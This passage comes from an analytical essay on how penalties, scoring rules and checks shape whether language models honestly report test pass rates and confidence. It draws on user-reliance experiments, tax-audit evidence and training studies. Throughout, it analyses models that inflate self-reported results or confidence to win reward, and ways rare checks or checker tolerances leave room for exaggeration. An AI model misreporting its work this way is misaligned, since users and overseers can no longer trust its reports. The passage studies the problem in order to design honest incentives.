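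Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested how the wording of an AI's answer alone affects whether people rely on it. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and asked them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. On a separate set of exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong.

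People who rely 65% of the time on answers that are right 85% of the time aren't necessarily credulous. They could even be too cautious, depending on how long it takes to look something up. It is more worrying that strongly worded answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, were wrong 49% of the time. Someone who sees only the wording can't tell which error rate applies, and no single level of reliance suits both models.

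Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how people respond to confident wrong answers. Participants solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 238 of 359 people could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one. People who consulted it followed correct answers on 92.7% of trials and wrong ones on 79.8%. Those without an assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when its answers were correct and 32% when they were wrong. People with an assistant were also more confident than those without (77% compared with 65%), although about half its answers were wrong.

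The 79.8% covers only the trials on which people chose to ask, about half of the total, and those who ask may be readier to accept an answer. The gap between 92.7% and 79.8% also shows that some people caught the error by thinking about the puzzle. That skill is different from discounting, which requires knowing how the speaker tends to exaggerate but doesn't require any knowledge of the subject.

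These experiments make it hard to assume that α, the share of people who would read an inflated 70% as 70%, is close to zero. They don't give a value for α, because the answers people saw were either right or wrong, or were worded with more or less confidence.

### Can users learn the discount?

Credulous users might not stay credulous. If a model always adds ten points, people who use it every day should notice, and eventually they would subtract ten without thinking.

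People can learn to discount exaggerated confidence under good conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence, which the researchers generated from a formula. In the overconfident version, an answer was more likely right than wrong only when stated confidence was above 75%. Over 50 trials with immediate feedback, participants' accuracy in this version rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten, and the share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. By the end they did as well as people whose AI stated its confidence accurately.

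The median participant finished in about nine minutes, so the correction isn't hard to learn. But the exaggeration followed a constant pattern, the task never changed, and participants learned immediately whether each judgment was correct. When the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants still hadn't adapted in the later trials.

Feedback appears to be the most important condition. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the third, with 420 psychology students, some talked with an AI assistant that argued for the correct answer on each of the first four questions, and others with one that argued for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth question,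 both assistants argued against a correct answer that the participant was highly confident in.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% persuaded | 48% persuaded |

With feedback, an assistant with a bad record lost most of its influence, but without feedback the record made no statistically significant difference. Participants in an earlier experiment without feedback were evidently somewhat aware of the errors, since they rated the consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than the consistently right one. They still followed the two equally often on the last question.

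Many people misplace their trust even when they get feedback. When Jones and colleagues asked a final question that participants were unsure about, an assistant with four known errors still persuaded 61% of them. Half of the 450 people in Shaw and Nave's third experiment received instant feedback and a cash bonus. The rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The design doesn't separate the effects of feedback and money, and most participants who got both still accepted the wrong answers.

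An assistant that is wrong every time should be much easier to catch than one that reports 60% as 70%. To find a ten-point gap, a user would need to compare many reports with many outcomes. Exaggeration is easier to detect in test reports, because a user who runs the code soon finds out how much of it works. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't already know. The outcome of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear, and it depends on much besides the advice. A person who asks a single question about a rare illness has no series of trials to learn from.

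The right discount also varies from task to task. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercially available models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who learned to discount a model's confidence on hard tasks would be wrong to do the same on the easiest ones. In the formula for the fixed grader, differences in g or k between tasks would produce this pattern, though models can also be overconfident without gaining from it.

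A new model can mislead even users who correctly discounted the old one's claims. Suppose a user has learned to subtract ten points, and the developer then raises the penalty on false claims until the model adds only two. The model with the 60% pass rate now claims 62%, and the user relies on its code as if the pass rate were 52%. Until the user learns the new discount, their belief is less accurate than it was with the old model, even though the new one is more honest.

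## Which penalties on caught lies would make reports honest?

Raising the penalty in Kartik's model makes a language model exaggerate less, but no finite penalty of that kind makes it honest, because a very small lie always carries almost no penalty. A developer can instead choose a penalty that is large even for the smallest lie. Whether reports become honest then depends on how the chance of detection and the size of the penalty change as the lie grows, and on how often the checker flags honest reports.

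### What a fine is worth after false alarms

In the opening section's example, the checker never flagged an honest report, and the expected penalty for a lie was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 (the chance of detection times the fine). Suppose the same checker also flags one honest report in ten. An honest model then loses 0.05 on average, and lying adds only another 0.10 to that. The effective cost of a lie is

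(true positive rate − false positive rate) × fine.

The honest report of 60% now averages 0.55, while the false report of 80% still averages 0.65. For the honest report to score higher, the fine has to exceed 1, compared with 0.67 when there are no false alarms. A checker that flags honest and false reports equally often creates no lying cost, however large the fine.

A developer can make up for false alarms with larger fines, but honest models then lose more too. A model that fails every test adds 1 to its score by claiming 100%, so with this checker only a fine above 5 deters it. At a fine of 5, an honest report loses 0.5 on average, so if models can avoid the check and score zero by giving no figure, those with a pass rate below 50% score higher on average by doing so.

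The formula also treats the two rates as fixed, although a policy in training may learn to tell lies that the detector misses.

### The penalty Kartik has in mind

Kartik counts audits as a source of lying costs when there is "a fixed probability of misreporting being detected and penalties are convex". Penalties are convex when each extra point of exaggeration adds more to the fine than the one before. Kartik calls this assumption substantive but natural. The model also requires a smooth cost, with no jump or corner at the truth, which is why the first point of exaggeration adds so little to the cost.

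Many real penalties have neither property. The flat deduction of 0.5 in the opening section's example doesn't grow with the size of the lie, and all of it applies as soon as the claim is false.

The predictions below for other penalties are calculated from the payoffs used so far and are not theorems from Kartik's paper. They use the condition that honest reporting is an equilibrium if no lie gains more than its expected penalty when the user believes every report. In the uniform-quadratic example, an exaggeration of size x gains 2bx − x².

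### Fines in proportion to the lie

Suppose the expected penalty is c|m − t|, so that every point of exaggeration adds the same penalty. Exaggerating by x then brings no net gain if cx is at least 2bx − x², which is true for every positive x whenever c is at least 2b. For b = 0.3 the threshold is 0.6. A model whose code passes 59% of the tests still gains 0.0059 by reporting 60%, as it did before, but the expected penalty at that threshold is now 0.0060. A finite penalty therefore makes honesty an equilibrium, which no value of k does in Kartik's model.

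Below the threshold, models exaggerate again. If types separate, a sender of type t that passes for type s has the payoff

−(s − t − b)² − c(m(s) − t).

This has to be highest at s = t, so 2b − c·m′(t) = 0, and m′(t) = 2b/c. If the model that fails every test claims 0%, the solution is

m(t) = (2b/c)t.

More distant imitations don't pay either. With these claims, the derivative of the payoff with respect to s is −2(s − t), so the payoff rises until s reaches t and falls afterwards. (Claims below the truth are worse still, because the sender pays a penalty to seem worse than it is.)

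Exaggeration is now (2b/c − 1)t. On a scale with no top it grows without limit, whereas the rising cost per point in Kartik's model keeps it below b/k. With b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, every separating type claims a fifth more than the truth, so a model with a 30% pass rate claims 36% and one with a 60% pass rate claims 72%. On a scale that ends at 100%, high types pool there as before. The pool starts at the true rate t where revealing oneself and claiming 100% give the same loss:

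b² + (2b − c)t = ((1 − t)/2 − b)² + c(1 − t),

which is about 73% here. As c rises towards 0.6, claims move towards the truth and the pool shrinks to nothing. A developer who sets c slightly too low therefore gets slightly inflated reports.

A small error in setting the fine matters much more with the fixed grader from the previous section, because it can switch every model from complete honesty to the largest possible lie. The reward is g·m − c|m − t|, so each added point gains g and loses c, regardless of how many points the model has already added. If c is below g, every model does best to claim 100%, and if c is above g, every model does best to tell the truth. For example, with g = 1, the model with the 60% pass rate scores 0.60 by being honest. Claiming 100% scores 0.64 at c = 0.9 but only 0.56 at c = 1.1.

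Proportional fines also need an accurate checker. Suppose the checker reruns the tests, but some of them pass or fail at random, so its measurement is off by up to w in either direction, with every error equally likely. It fines the model c for each unit between the claim and the measurement. For an exaggeration x no larger than w, the expected fine is

c(x² + w²)/(2w).

This is Kartik's squared cost with k = c/(2w), plus a constant that applies to honest models too. With g = 1, c = 2 and errors of up to ten points, k is 10, and the model does best to exaggerate by five points. An exact checker with the same fine would make it honest. When a claim is near the truth, raising it by a point moves it away from the measurement about half the time and toward it the other half, so small exaggerations again add almost nothing to the expected fine. The same is true of any checker that treats overstatement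 and understatement alike and whose errors vary continuously and are equally likely in both directions.

A developer might respond by fining only claims that exceed the measurement. This rule fines an honest model whenever the checker measures too low, and the model can reduce those fines by claiming less than the truth. With the errors above, honest reporting is optimal only when c is exactly twice g. At c = 4, the model with the 60% pass rate does best by claiming 55%.

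### The same fine for every lie

A flat fine, by contrast, always deters small lies but may not deter large ones. In the quadratic example, the gain from a lie peaks at b², when the exaggeration equals b, so a flat expected penalty of 0.09 is enough to make honesty an equilibrium at b = 0.3. If there are no false alarms, nobody pays the fine in that equilibrium.

The threshold is that low because this sender wants the user to rely only 30 points more than the pass rate warrants. If a sender always wants more reliance, its payoff is the user's estimate of the pass rate, minus F if it lies. A lie can gain this sender as much as 1, so only an F of at least 1 deters every type. For smaller penalties, the outcome follows in three steps.

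Every lie carries the same expected penalty, so a liar picks whichever claim leads to the most reliance. All the claims that liars use must therefore lead to the same level of reliance, A. If one claim led to more, every liar would switch to it, and a careful user would trust it less.

The worst types have the most to gain from lying, so types below some cutoff t* lie and the rest are honest. The user fully believes honest claims between t* and A. After any claim above A, the user relies at A, because liars and honest models both make such claims. The type at the cutoff must be indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so t* = A − F.

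Finally, A has to be the correct average for the liars and the honest types above A taken together. The amount by which the liars fall short of A must equal the amount by which those honest types exceed it:

t*(A − t*/2) = (1 − A)²/2.

Substituting A − F for t* gives

A = (1 + F²)/2 and t* = (1 − F)²/2.

| Expected penalty F | Share of models that lie | Liars claim more than | User's expected loss |
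|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 52% | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 62.5% | 0.057 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 82% | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0% | no lies | 0 |

At F = 0.2, a third of the models lie, with an average pass rate of 16% and an average claim of 84%. The other two thirds are honest, including every model with a pass rate above 32%. This is the reverse of Kartik's equilibrium, where the worst types exaggerate a little and reveal themselves, and the better ones pool at the top. A squared cost would deter a model that fails nearly every test from claiming 84%, but a flat fine penalizes that claim no more than a claim of 5%.

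The share of reports that are honest is a poor measure of what a penalty has achieved, because here most reports are honest and yet they barely reduce the user's expected loss. That loss is 0.081, compared with 0.083 for a user who ignores every report. Honest reports below 52% are informative, but the user can't tell a true claim of 90% from a false one and relies at 0.52 after either. If liars of all types spread their claims in the same way, about 18% of the models that claim 60% are lying, as are about 57% of those that claim 100%.

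The user's suspicion also reduces the number of lies because it limits what a liar can gain, but a grader that takes claims at face value sets no such limit. With g = 1 and F = 0.2, every model with a pass rate below 80% does best by claiming 100%. In the opening section's example, too, a claim of 100% would have averaged 0.20 more than the claim of 80%, at the same risk.

Economists have studied flat costs mainly as a description of conscience. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, consider a person who draws a random number, reports any number they like, and receives money based only on the report. In their model, the internal cost of lying can include a fixed part and a part that depends on the size of the lie. People in the model also want to seem honest.

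If the cost were only fixed, everyone who lied would report the highest number, as with the grader. In the experiment, the highest number was the most common lie, but some people told smaller ones. A cost that grows with the lie would explain this. So would the wish to seem honest, since an audience that knows liars favour the highest number will doubt anyone who reports it. Gneezy and colleagues found more of these partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see the true number than when the experimenter could check it. A cost that depended only on the size of the lie would be the same in both conditions, so people seem to tell partial lies at least partly to avoid suspicion. In the calculation above, suspicion similarly spreads the lies over all the claims from 52% to 100%.

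Related results are starting to appear for penalties with an upper limit, the simplest being a flat fine. Bertomeu reports that Caskey (2026) finds that these penalties can make low types pool, and that in some settings senders can use only two distinct messages.

### A margin of error

Checkers often ignore small discrepancies. A developer might count a reported pass rate as false only if it is more than ten points too high, because test results vary from run to run or to avoid punishing rounding. Suppose the checker knows the true rate exactly and flags all claims that differ from it by more than a tolerance τ, and no others. Suppose also that the fine is large enough to keep everyone within the tolerance.

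Every model whose true pass rate is at least τ below 100% then overstates it by exactly τ. With a tolerance of ten points, the model with the 60% pass rate claims 70%. Under the fixed grader, this claim earns the highest reward, because claiming less gains nothing and claiming more triggers the fine. Making the fine a hundred times larger would not change these claims, because no model incurs it.

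With a careful user, the argument is the one about Grossman's apples. Only models with pass rates of at least 60% can safely claim 70%, so "70%" has the same meaning as "at least 60%". A model at 65% would distinguish itself by claiming 75%, and the user can therefore take a claim of 70% to mean exactly 60%. Models above 90% have no room to add ten points. They all claim 100%, and the user relies at 0.95. (This assumes a sender that always wants more reliance. In the quadratic example, the same equilibrium exists as long as the tolerance is no more than four times the bias.)

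A tolerance also bounds exaggeration, as in Kartik's model, but for a different reason. Doubling the fine halves the exaggeration under a squared cost, whereas only narrowing the tolerance reduces it here. A developer who raises the fine several times and sees no change in the exaggeration has reason to suspect that the checker has a tolerance.

The pattern of claims alone is weaker evidence about the penalty. Guttman, Kadan and Kandel (2006) show in *A rational expectations theory of kinks in financial reporting* that a jump or cluster in reported numbers need not come from a threshold in the rules. In their model, a manager whose pay depends on the share price can inflate reported earnings at a cost, and investors adjust for this. The distribution of true earnings and the pay scheme are both smooth, and in one equilibrium the reports are smooth too, so investors can infer true earnings.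 In other equilibria, managers with middling earnings pool on the same reports, which produces jumps in the distribution of reported earnings, while managers with very low or very high earnings still reveal theirs. Pooling lets managers spend less on manipulation on average.

### When bigger lies are easier to catch

Real checkers usually catch large lies more often than small ones. Let p(x) be the chance of catching an exaggeration of size x, and suppose every caught lie draws the same fine. Deterring small lies depends on how fast p rises from zero. Small lies bring no net gain if the expected penalty for the first point of exaggeration is at least as large as the gain from that point. Because p can't exceed 1, deterring large lies requires a fine larger than the most a lie can gain.

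The checker measures the pass rate with an error of up to ten points in either direction, every error equally likely. If it flags only claims that are more than ten points above its measurement, it never flags an honest report. It catches a two-point exaggeration one time in ten, a ten-point exaggeration half the time, and an exaggeration of 20 points or more every time.

With a fine of 1.1 and the fixed grader at g = 1, each of the first 20 points of exaggeration adds 0.055 to the expected penalty and only 0.01 to the score. Beyond 20 points, the model is certain to lose 1.1 and can't gain more than 1. Every model therefore does best by being honest. The checker's random errors help because they give every exaggeration some chance of being caught, whereas an exact checker with the same ten-point margin would have let every model add ten points safely.

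This result assumes that errors of almost ten points are as common as small ones, but large errors are usually rarer. If the likelihood of an error falls linearly to zero at ten points, the checker catches a two-point exaggeration only 2% of the time. For exaggerations of up to ten points, the chance of detection is 50x² and the expected penalty is 55x². This is a squared cost with k = 55, so some exaggeration is again optimal, but only about 0.9 points, which a developer would hardly notice. In practice, how steeply the penalty rises over the first few points matters more than whether honesty is exactly optimal.

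Fines that grow with the lie can make reports less honest, even though they seem fairer. For the checker with equally likely errors, replacing the flat fine of 1.1 with a fine of 5.5 times the exaggeration keeps the fine the same at 20 points and raises it for every larger lie. But smaller lies now draw a smaller fine, and the checker rarely catches them. For lies of up to 20 points, the expected penalty is (x/0.2) × 5.5x, or 27.5x², so very small lies carry almost no expected penalty. The model that was honest under the flat fine now does best to exaggerate by about two points.

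### Evidence from tax audits

Tax returns are the best-studied case of penalties on caught misreports. A tax authority resembles the fixed grader, since the tax bill depends on the income a person declares and not on what anyone infers from it. If the fine is proportional to the hidden income and the chance of an audit is fixed, a taxpayer who cared only about average income would hide either everything or nothing. The taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model dislikes risk, and so may hide only part of their income. Training that maximises average reward doesn't build in this dislike of risk, so the all-or-nothing prediction fits a language model better than a taxpayer, although KL regularization would soften it.

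The most useful field evidence comes from a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers, analysed in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Evasion depended heavily on whether a third party, such as an employer, also reported the income to the authority. In the 2010 working-paper version, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income with third-party reports and 37% for income without them. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these rates imply that Danes hid about 2% of income overall.

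Third-party reports make detection likely even for a small lie, because the authority can compare two numbers without opening an audit. This means p rises very steeply from zero. When only the taxpayer reports the income, the authority has nothing to compare, so the chance of detection is little more than the chance of an audit. If fines were similar for both kinds of income, the expected-penalty formula would predict the difference in evasion rates.

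Nobody randomly assigned people to the two kinds of income, so people whose income no one else reports may differ in other ways, including how willing they are to cheat. Audits also miss some hidden income, especially where there is no paper trail, so the true gap may be wider than 0.3% versus 37%.

The random audits and letters provide stronger evidence that detection itself matters. People the authority audited declared substantially more self-reported income the next year. Kleven and colleagues infer that an audit changes people's estimate of the chance of detection. The letters also raised declared income, especially when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This effect did not require any change in the fines.

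Higher marginal tax rates, which make each hidden krone worth more, also increased evasion. The researchers measured this by looking at how reported incomes cluster around the points where the Danish tax rate jumps. The effect on evasion was small compared with the effect on legal tax avoidance.

These findings support the part of the formula about the chance of detection, but they provide less evidence about the shape of the penalty. An evasion rate of 37% could come from many people each hiding a little or a few hiding nearly everything, and those outcomes are very different in the calculations above.

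Taxpayers can respond to a warning letter before paying any fine, whereas a language model in training learns about a penalty in the reward only from the responses that the checker flags. A fine of 100 on one lie in a hundred has the same expected value as a fine of 1 on every lie. But if the model tells only a few dozen lies in a training run, the checker may not catch any of them, and the fine of 100 would then have no effect.

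## Can penalties on wrong answers make stated confidence honest?

In the cases so far, the checker could measure the fact that the model reported, at least roughly, by rerunning the tests and comparing pass rates. But when a model says it is 90% sure of an answer, nobody else can look up how sure it is. A wrong answer doesn't show that the 90% was false, because a model that is right nine times in ten is still wrong one time in ten. Even so, a developer can create Kartik's lying cost exactly by penalizing wrong answers in a particular way.

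Let p be the true chance that the model's answer is right, given everything the model has to go on, and let m be the confidence it states. The checker records 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then deducts the square of the gap between m and that outcome. The expected deduction is

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = (m − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on m, so it doesn't affect which stated confidence scores best. The rest is Kartik's squared lying cost with k = 1 and p as the type, although the checker never observes p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states 60%, it loses 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24. If it states 80%, it loses 0.04 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.28. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 exaggeration.

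Statisticians call this kind of formula a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The squared-error version is the Brier score.

The penalty matches Kartik's lying cost only on average. Stating 70% confidence instead of an honest 60% raises the expected penalty by 0.01, but on any single answer it lowers the penalty by 0.07 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.13 if it is wrong. The average difference reaches two standard errors only after nearly 400 such answers. A training run can include that many for common kinds of question, but perhaps not for rare ones.

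### When sounding sure earns a reward

A proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal only if nothing else in the reward depends on the stated confidence. Suppose raters like confident answers, so that the reward rises by g for each unit of confidence. Suppose also that the developer checks only a share π of answers, chosen at random, and multiplies the squared error by k. This is the fixed grader again, with πk in place of k, so the model does best to state

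m = p + g/(2πk), capped at 1.

At g = 0.2 and k = 1, a model adds 10 percentage points to its true confidence if the developer checks every answer, and 40 points if the developer checks one in four. In that second case, the model states 90% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and 100% confidence in any answer with a chance of 60% or more.

Quadrupling k would bring the exaggeration back to ten points, provided the model can't tell which answers the developer will check. If the model can tell, its best strategy is to overstate its confidence in those answers by ten points at the original k, or two and a half at the higher k, and to claim 100% on all the others.

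Other smooth proper scoring rules change the pattern of exaggeration but don't remove it. The logarithmic score deducts the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The penalty for being wrong at a stated 100% is infinite, so no model claims 100% unless it is certain. With g = 0.2 and every answer checked, a model with a true chance of 95% states about 96% under the logarithmic score, whereas under squared error it would state 100%. At a true chance of 60%, it states about 65% under the logarithmic score.

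### Rewarding right answers as well

Developers want right answers as well as accurate confidence, and the two goals can conflict. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing on the scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model gains nothing this way if its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in its stated confidence. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance.

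The proof extends to other bounded scoring rules, but the logarithmic score is unbounded. With that score and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

The same problem limits how far a developer can raise k. At k = 4, an answer with a 60% chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence of 60% earns 0.6 − 4 × 0.24 = −0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. A developer who raises k to make up for rare checks therefore has to raise the reward for right answers too.

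Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

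Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured within groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The first two columns below are for questions like those in training, and the last two are averages over six other datasets.

| Model | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
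| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With squared-error penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only to be right had an accuracy of 63% and a calibration error of 37 points. Those figures add up to 100, as one would expect from a model that claims near certainty every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The squared-error penalty removed nearly all of the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

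This is what the formula predicts for g = 0 and π = 1, since Damani and colleagues gave no reward for sounding confident and they checked every answer. They also used no KL regularization, which might have kept the policy closer to its starting point. The experiment doesn't test the prediction for a positive g or for rare checks. The comparison model's training never scored its stated confidence, so it didn't reward any particular value.

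The error was still 21 points on the other datasets. The derivation gives no guarantee there, because the model has to estimate its chance of being right on kinds of questions it was never corrected on during training.

### Calibrated forecasts that still mislead

A model can have low calibration error without being honest about each answer. Suppose users install a program only if the model gives it at least a 60% chance of working, and the model gains from every installation. Half its programs have a 90% chance of working and half have a 20% chance. If the model reported these chances honestly, users would install only the first half.

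The model could instead label all the good programs and three quarters of the bad ones "60%", and the rest "20%". Of the programs it labels 60%, exactly 60% work. Its calibration error is zero, yet users now install 87.5% of the programs. They gain nothing from the forecasts, because a program with a 60% chance of working is only just worth installing.

In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) model a platform that sends probability forecasts to a customer and bears a cost when they are miscalibrated. The earlier version, *Costly Miscalibration in Communication* (2018), defines this cost by the gap between the probability the platform states and the true probability given that statement. In Kartik's model, the cost instead depends on how each claim compares with the truth about the particular sender who makes it.

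When the cost of miscalibration is low, the platform's forecasts are "more distant" and the customer responds to them less, much as Kartik's receiver discounts inflated claims. When the cost is high, Guo and Shmaya show that the platform can earn as much as if it could commit in advance to a rule for making forecasts. In the example above, a platform that could commit would label 87.5% of programs as "60%". A high cost therefore makes the forecasts believable without making the platform tell the customer everything it knows.

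A squared-error penalty on each answer discourages misstating confidence. Stating 60% confidence in a program that has a 90% chance of being correct adds 0.09 to the expected penalty, and stating 60% for one that has a 20% chance adds 0.16. Developers who want honest confidence should therefore train on squared error or another proper scoring rule, not on calibration error alone.

### The option to say "I don't know"

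Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", and they don't ask for a stated confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason why models still produce confident falsehoods after training. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model optimized for such tests should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

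The simplest remedy is a flat penalty. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and abstaining 0, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p). The model therefore does best to answer when

p > L/(1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t, setting the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and stating both in the question. The formula gives penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, although their list of examples gives 2 for the 75% threshold. When the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Otherwise, a cautious model does better under heavy penalties and a bold one does better under light penalties.

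A user learns less from this than from an honest percentage, because answers with a 76% and a 99% chance of being right look the same. But the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, so it has no number to inflate. Abstaining also has a fixed score here, whereas in Kartik's model a receiver punishes silence by assuming the worst.

Rare checks can undo the scheme completely. Suppose the developer checks a share π of answers and gives unchecked answers the full point, as a rater might who can't verify an answer but likes getting one. The expected score for answering becomes (1 − π) + π[p − L(1 − p)], and the threshold falls to

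(πL − (1 − π)) / (π(1 + L)).

With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 75% if the developer checks every answer and 50% if the developer checks half. If the developer checks one answer in four, the threshold falls to zero and the model always answers. Its expected score is then exactly p, the same as under a test with no penalty. Restoring the 75% threshold at that rate of checking would require a penalty of 15.

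An easier solution is to give unchecked answers zero, the same as abstaining. Answering then has an expected score of π[p − L(1 − p)], which is positive under the same condition as before, so the threshold stays at 75% however rarely the developer checks. A low π still slows training, because fewer answers provide a training signal.

### Training models to abstain

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with L = 1, so right answers scored 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a set of factual questions called CRAG. A second language model judged whether each answer was right. For comparison, they also trained with a two-valued reward that scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers.

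Before training, Llama with access to retrieved documents answered 49% of questions correctly and 44% wrongly. Training with the two-valued reward raised right answers to 60% but left 40% wrong, and the model almost never abstained. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by about half, to 19%, while right answers fell only slightly, to 57%, and the model abstained on 24%. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other trained models gave wrong answers nearly every time.

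Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining, which gives a rough test of the threshold formula. Answering has an expected score of 2p − 1, so if abstaining scores r, the model should answer when p exceeds (1 + r)/2.

| Score for abstaining | Predicted threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
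| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as predicted. From the second row to the third, right answers fall by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6, so about 63% of the answers the model gives up would have been right. That fits the formula, which predicts between 50% and 75%. From the first row to the second, the figure is only 13%, while the formula predicts between 25% and 50%. The model trained with a score of −0.5 seems to have kept guessing on some questions where abstaining would have scored better. These are separate training runs, so small differences between rows could be chance.

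Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best score for abstaining. But they mainly measure success by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what a score of zero trains the model to maximize. A hospital that considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right one is good would want the model to abstain when its confidence is below 75%.

What the models learned about when to decline questions applied beyond CRAG. On grade-school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its right answers rose slightly. It abstained on only 2.7% of these problems, compared with 91% under a method that simply taught it to say "I don't know" on questions it had failed.

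### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus abstentions (Artificial Analysis, 2025). This is how often a model gives an answer when it doesn't have the right one.

The rates for leading models in late 2026 differ widely. The first two below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

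| Model | Developer | Guesses when it lacks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

Rates can also change quickly within one company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy, so knowing a lot doesn't require a high rate.

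Even an honest model would have a rate above zero. If its chances of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and it answered whenever they were above 50%, it would answer 20% of the questions it failed to get right wrongly and decline the rest. A low rate isn't always impressive, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

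Some leaderboards have started to penalize guessing since Kalai and colleagues criticized them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the weight in the company's main index, and avoiding guesses another 5%. With these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right and guesses wrong on half the rest, one more answer raises its index score only if that answer has more than about a 77% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

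GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the same index with a rate of 59%, so a company can still compete while doing little to discourage guesses. The figures don't show which training rewards produced the differences, and they aren't estimates of L or π.

### Mistakes and lies

All these penalties apply to honest mistakes as well as lies. Under squared error, a model that has a 90% chance of being right and says so still loses 0.09 on average, and one that accurately reports a 50% chance loses 0.25. These losses are the p(1 − p) term in the first formula. Many honest mistakes come from gaps in what a model could have learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors.

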